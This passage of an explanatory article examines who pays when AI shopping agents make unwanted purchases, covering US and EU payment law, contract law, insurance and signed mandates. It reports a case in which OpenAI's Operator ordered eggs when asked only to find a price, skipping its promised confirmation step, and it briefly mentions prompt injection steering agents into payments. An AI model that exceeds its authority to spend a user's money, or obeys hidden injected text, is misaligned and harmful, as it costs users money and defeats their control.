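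The bank would say that an Instacart password can start a payment because it gives access to the saved debit card. Fowler would say that the password opens an account at a shop, not at a bank. Mondaq treats disputes between customers and banks as largely settled in the bank's favour, but its explanation of Regulation E concerns a consumer who hands over credentials so that an agent can make payments. That explanation applies well to an agent that overspends a holiday budget, but less clearly to one that a customer told only to look for eggs.

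Businesses have less protection. According to Mondaq, state law governs commercial payment orders and all wire transfers. If the bank and the customer have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it. A small company whose agent wires money to the wrong supplier could therefore have no claim against its bank.

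A customer may have a better case if an attacker hijacked the agent. Under the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* (2021), a consumer tricked by a fraudster into sharing account details has not "furnished" an access device, so the resulting transfers can count as unauthorised. The FAQs do not address prompt injection, where the attacker deceives the agent after the customer has willingly given it access. A court could treat the attacker as the person who started the transfer, or it could focus on the customer's original decision to share the login.

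### Whether a contract exists

Even if the card issuer refunded Fowler, Instacart could still claim under contract law that he owed it for the eggs. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law. The act defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that a person uses to start an action or respond to electronic records without human review.

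Under section 14 of the act, electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew about or reviewed what they did. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14* enacts the rule in the same words. Fowler could not escape the order simply by saying he was away from his computer.

Fowler would have a better argument about intention. Under the official comments, the intention needed for a contract comes from how people program and use the machine. Fowler used Operator to find a price, so he could argue that his use showed no intention to buy. Instacart could point to another comment, which describes an electronic agent as a tool and holds whoever uses it generally responsible for the results.

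The comments are less clear about who that person is when a company runs an agent for someone else. They attribute an electronic record to the person "operating or programing the machine". Fowler gave Operator its task, but OpenAI programmed it and kept it running. In the drafters' example, a business computer reordered goods when stock fell to a level the owner had set in advance, whereas nobody had set any such conditions for buying the eggs.

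The drafters wrote in 1999 that future agents might act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and that courts could interpret the definition accordingly. They did not say whether such autonomy should make users more or less responsible.

Section 10 of the act lets people get out of some mistaken orders, but it assumes that the human is the customer and the machine belongs to the shop. It covers someone who types 1,000 instead of 100 on a website that offers no chance to correct the error. The customer must notify the shop promptly, take reasonable steps to return the goods and have received no benefit from them. The section doesn't cover Operator's order because a machine made the error, which leaves Fowler with the general law of mistake. The comments recommend a confirmation screen to protect the customer, but this doesn't work if the customer's own agent clicks through it.

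### The same purchase in Europe

Under PSD2, a payment is unauthorised if the payer did not consent to it. Consent must be given in the form the payer and the payment provider agreed on, and the payer can also give it through the shop. A European bank could argue that using a saved card and passing any required security check was the agreed form. The customer could reply that the form is irrelevant if they never consented. PSD2 does not mention AI agents, so this is open to interpretation.

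European customers have an advantage in how soon they are refunded. Article 73 of the directive requires the provider to refund an unauthorised payment immediately, and no later than the end of the following business day. If the bank accepts that the customer did not consent, the customer gets the money back without waiting for the companies to settle who should bear the loss.

The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) gives 14 December 2026 as the provisional date for the European Parliament's vote on a new Payment Services Regulation and a third Payment Services Directive. Most of the provisions would not apply until late 2028 or 2029. The regulation keeps the next-day refund, except when the provider has objectively justified grounds to suspect fraud or gross negligence.

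The regulation also gives customers a right to a refund when a fraudster manipulates them by posing as their payment provider. Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) adds that the provider would have to prove any fraud or gross negligence by the customer. This right would not cover a payment made because an agent misunderstood its task, since no one impersonated the provider. It would cover a prompt injection only if the hidden text was presented as coming from the provider and a court accepted that deceiving the agent was the same as deceiving the customer.

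### The case for each party paying

Under most of the American rules, the user is likely to bear the loss if nobody else agrees to pay. The main reason, according to Greenwood's *Disputes and friendly fraud in agentic commerce*, is that the consumer supplied the payment details and permitted the agent to make that kind of transaction. Users can also choose what access to give, and bearing the loss encourages them to be careful. But Fowler had not given permission to buy. He also had OpenAI's assurance that Operator would ask before ordering anything, and he could not test or repair that safeguard.

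The agent's provider is much better placed to prevent the loss. OpenAI controlled the confirmation step, had access to the records of Operator's actions and could correct the fault for every customer at once. A provider would object that it cannot know what each customer wanted, and that promising to pay for every regretted purchase would invite false claims. This objection is serious when the instruction was vague, but weak in the case of the eggs, because OpenAI could check whether Operator had asked for confirmation without knowing what Fowler wanted.

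A customer might sue the provider for breach of contract or for exceeding the authority it was given, but according to Mondaq, current law doesn't settle such disputes. The two sides could also dispute the size of the loss. If a court deducted the value of the eggs, using Mercato's price of $5.99, Fowler's loss would be $25.44. Few people would sue over that amount, so a provider could avoid paying for thousands of small mistakes.

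Insurance could spread these losses. *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the Agentic Risk Standard, proposed by researchers from Microsoft Research, Google DeepMind, Columbia University and two companies. Under the standard, an agent's fee would stay in escrow until someone had verified the work. For tasks that involve the user's money, the provider would also post collateral, and an underwriter could charge a premium and promise to reimburse the user if the agent failed.

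Lichtenberg writes that nobody currently has to pay the user back. This overstates the law, given the refund rules above, but it fairly describes what many users could expect after an agent's own mistake. The researchers admit that pricing the risk accurately will be difficult.

For groceries, the premium might be small. In the earlier example of 1 million orders, 1,600 unwanted ones went through and cost about $50,000, or 5 cents per order before administrative costs. If the agent missed 40 per cent of the confirmations for unwanted orders, the cost would be about 25 cents per order. The number of dishonest claims is more uncertain. If one customer in 100 falsely disowned a $31.43 order, those claims would add 31 cents per order, about six times the 5 cents for genuine claims in the first example.

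Merchants also worry about "friendly fraud", in which a customer makes a purchase and later disputes it, because an agent gives that customer a plausible excuse. The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 flags dispute risk gap in agentic commerce* reports a related concern from Chargebacks911, which sells software for handling payment disputes. Fraud systems look for human patterns in purchases, devices and browsing sessions, and agents behave so consistently that those signals become less useful. The company benefits from this concern, but the technical point is plausible.

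The argument for making the merchant pay is mostly practical. Merchants already have duties to prevent fraudulent purchases, and they usually bear the risk when a customer pays online without presenting a card. *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them* (Kahn, 2026) reports a panel at which the consultant Matt Maher said that if his agent bought an unwanted blazer from Gap, he would still complain to Gap and expect a refund, which he called "perceptual liability". A large clothing chain may take the blazer back to keep a loyal customer, but a grocer cannot resell delivered eggs, and Instacart could not see that Fowler had asked his agent only for a price.

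Card issuers already have staff and procedures for disputes, and can absorb a small loss more easily than most customers, but they lack evidence. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a report from a banking conference in November, notes that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. An issuer that paid every claim could not reliably distinguish Fowler from someone who had changed his mind. If it passed each loss to the merchant, it would have little reason to try to tell them apart.

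For the egg purchase, the case against OpenAI is the strongest, because it promised and controlled the safeguard and admitted that the safeguard had failed. In other disputes, a customer who approved the item and the price should pay for it, and a merchant that ignored a clear instruction not to sell should bear its own loss.

### Provider terms, refunds and rulings

Contracts may settle some disputes before these arguments arise. Maher expects many large companies to use their website and shopping-service terms to protect themselves from liability for agents' errors. Such terms can bind only those who agreed to them, so an agreement between Fowler and OpenAI would not decide what Instacart or the card issuer could claim. A clause making the user responsible for everything the agent did would also be hard to reconcile with a promise that the agent would ask first.

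If an agent clicked "I agree", it may be unclear whether the user has accepted the shop's terms. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Now Shop and Pay; Regulators Race to Catch Up* (2026) summarises advice from the law firm Sheppard Mullin that merchants check for a human or have users explicitly authorise their agents to accept terms. Checking for a human would also block legitimate agents. Explicit authorisation would give the merchant better evidence that the user accepted the terms, but a general permission to accept terms does not give the agent permission to buy.

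American Express has made the clearest public promise to pay. According to The Paypers, the card company committed in early 2026 to cover erroneous purchases by registered agents on its network. Covering only registered agents gives developers a reason to join the scheme, but it excludes any agent that logs in to a shop as the customer. The promise also came a year too late to help Fowler, whose article does not mention an offer of compensation from OpenAI.

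In the panel discussion reported by Kahn, Melissa Bridgeford, whose company makes shopping agents, said the industry had not agreed on how to handle fraud, refunds or returns. Courtney Robinson of the finance platform Akoya said companies were negotiating liability case by case. These negotiations are about how companies divide a loss among themselves, so they do not conflict with Mondaq's view that the rules between a customer and a bank are fairly clear.

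Regulators had issued no formal guidance on shopping agents by February 2026, according to PYMNTS. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, had warned its members about agents that act beyond a user's "actual or intended scope and authority", Lichtenberg reports, but that warning applies to investment firms. Greenwood found no definitive ruling on mistaken purchases. The appeals court's decision on Perplexity's shopping agent did not settle who pays for an unwanted order.

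A customer can improve his position by acting quickly. He should tell the card issuer and the shop that he did not approve the order, try to cancel or return it, and avoid using the goods. He should also withdraw the agent's access and save the conversation containing his instructions. These steps would help him argue under the American rules that the agent lacked authority and that he did not benefit from the purchase. They would also show a European bank that he had denied from the start that he consented.

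### How a signed mandate could settle a dispute

Much of this uncertainty comes from missing evidence. *When The AI Purchase Goes Wrong, Who Pays*, a law firm article on Mondaq, predicts that in many disputes the loss will fall on whoever cannot prove their version of events.

A signed payment mandate is meant to prove what limits the user approved. Software calculates its digital signature from those limits and a secret key. If someone later changes "no purchase" to "purchases up to $40", the signature no longer matches, and a shop or bank can detect the change.

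Luitel describes how this could work for his example of a shirt that an agent buys against instructions:

- The agent's provider turns the request into limits that other systems can read, such as 15 minutes of searching and no purchase.
- The user checks and approves those limits. The provider then signs them together with the identity of the user's account and of the agent.
- A random reference number for that one task accompanies every request the agent makes.
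- At checkout, the shop compares the order with the limits and refuses it.
- The shop, payment service and provider each keep a record under the same reference number, in a form that reveals later changes.

A mandate like this would have stopped the egg purchase even if Operator had misread Fowler's remark about extra eggs. If Operator had misread the task before drawing up the limits, Fowler could have spotted the mistake when he approved them. The mandate would also protect Instacart if a customer approved a dozen eggs at $31.43 and then denied it, because Instacart could produce the signed approval.

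Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides part of this. It records the user's approved limits and the information each company received, according to Luitel. Card networks are developing similar controls. Visa requires companies that provide agentic payments to register, verify the user's instruction, enforce matching limits and keep records of each transaction, according to Mondaq. Mastercard has also issued rules or guidance.

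Records of a broad instruction will leave more room for argument. Wagner and Mushahwar, in *Who Said ‘Buy’?*, imagine a customer who asks an agent to find the best deal on running shoes and receives a pair they would never have chosen. A mandate for "running shoes under $120" would show that the agent kept to the budget, but not that the customer wanted that pair or had even read the mandate before approving it.

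Wagner and Mushahwar advise companies to check whether their contracts give them access to the agent's logs and records of the user's intent. A merchant without access could lose a dispute even though evidence in its favour exists. Individual customers usually cannot negotiate this access, which is a good reason for the provider to give them a copy of the mandate automatically.

AP2 also does not decide who bears the loss, nor does it specify how long each company must keep its evidence or how anyone can retrieve it later. Luitel considers both matters essential. A bank could hold a valid record of a "no purchase" limit and still have no rule for deciding whether to charge the merchant or the agent's provider.

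A mandate can stop a computer-use agent's order only if the shop or payment service knows to look for one. Operator's order could pass as one Fowler had placed himself. Shops could refuse orders from any agent without a mandate, but they would first have to recognise the agent. Its developer could make this easier by having the agent identify itself at checkout, though some shops might then block the agent altogether.

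The AI AGENT Act, which US Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users under limited, revocable authority to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to identify or develop standards for proving that a user had delegated authority. Luitel points out that the bill does not expressly require a chain of evidence linking the user's instruction to the shop's and payment service's records. NIST's draft on agent identity, published in February, begins with agents that work inside organisations and leaves consumer agents for possible later work.
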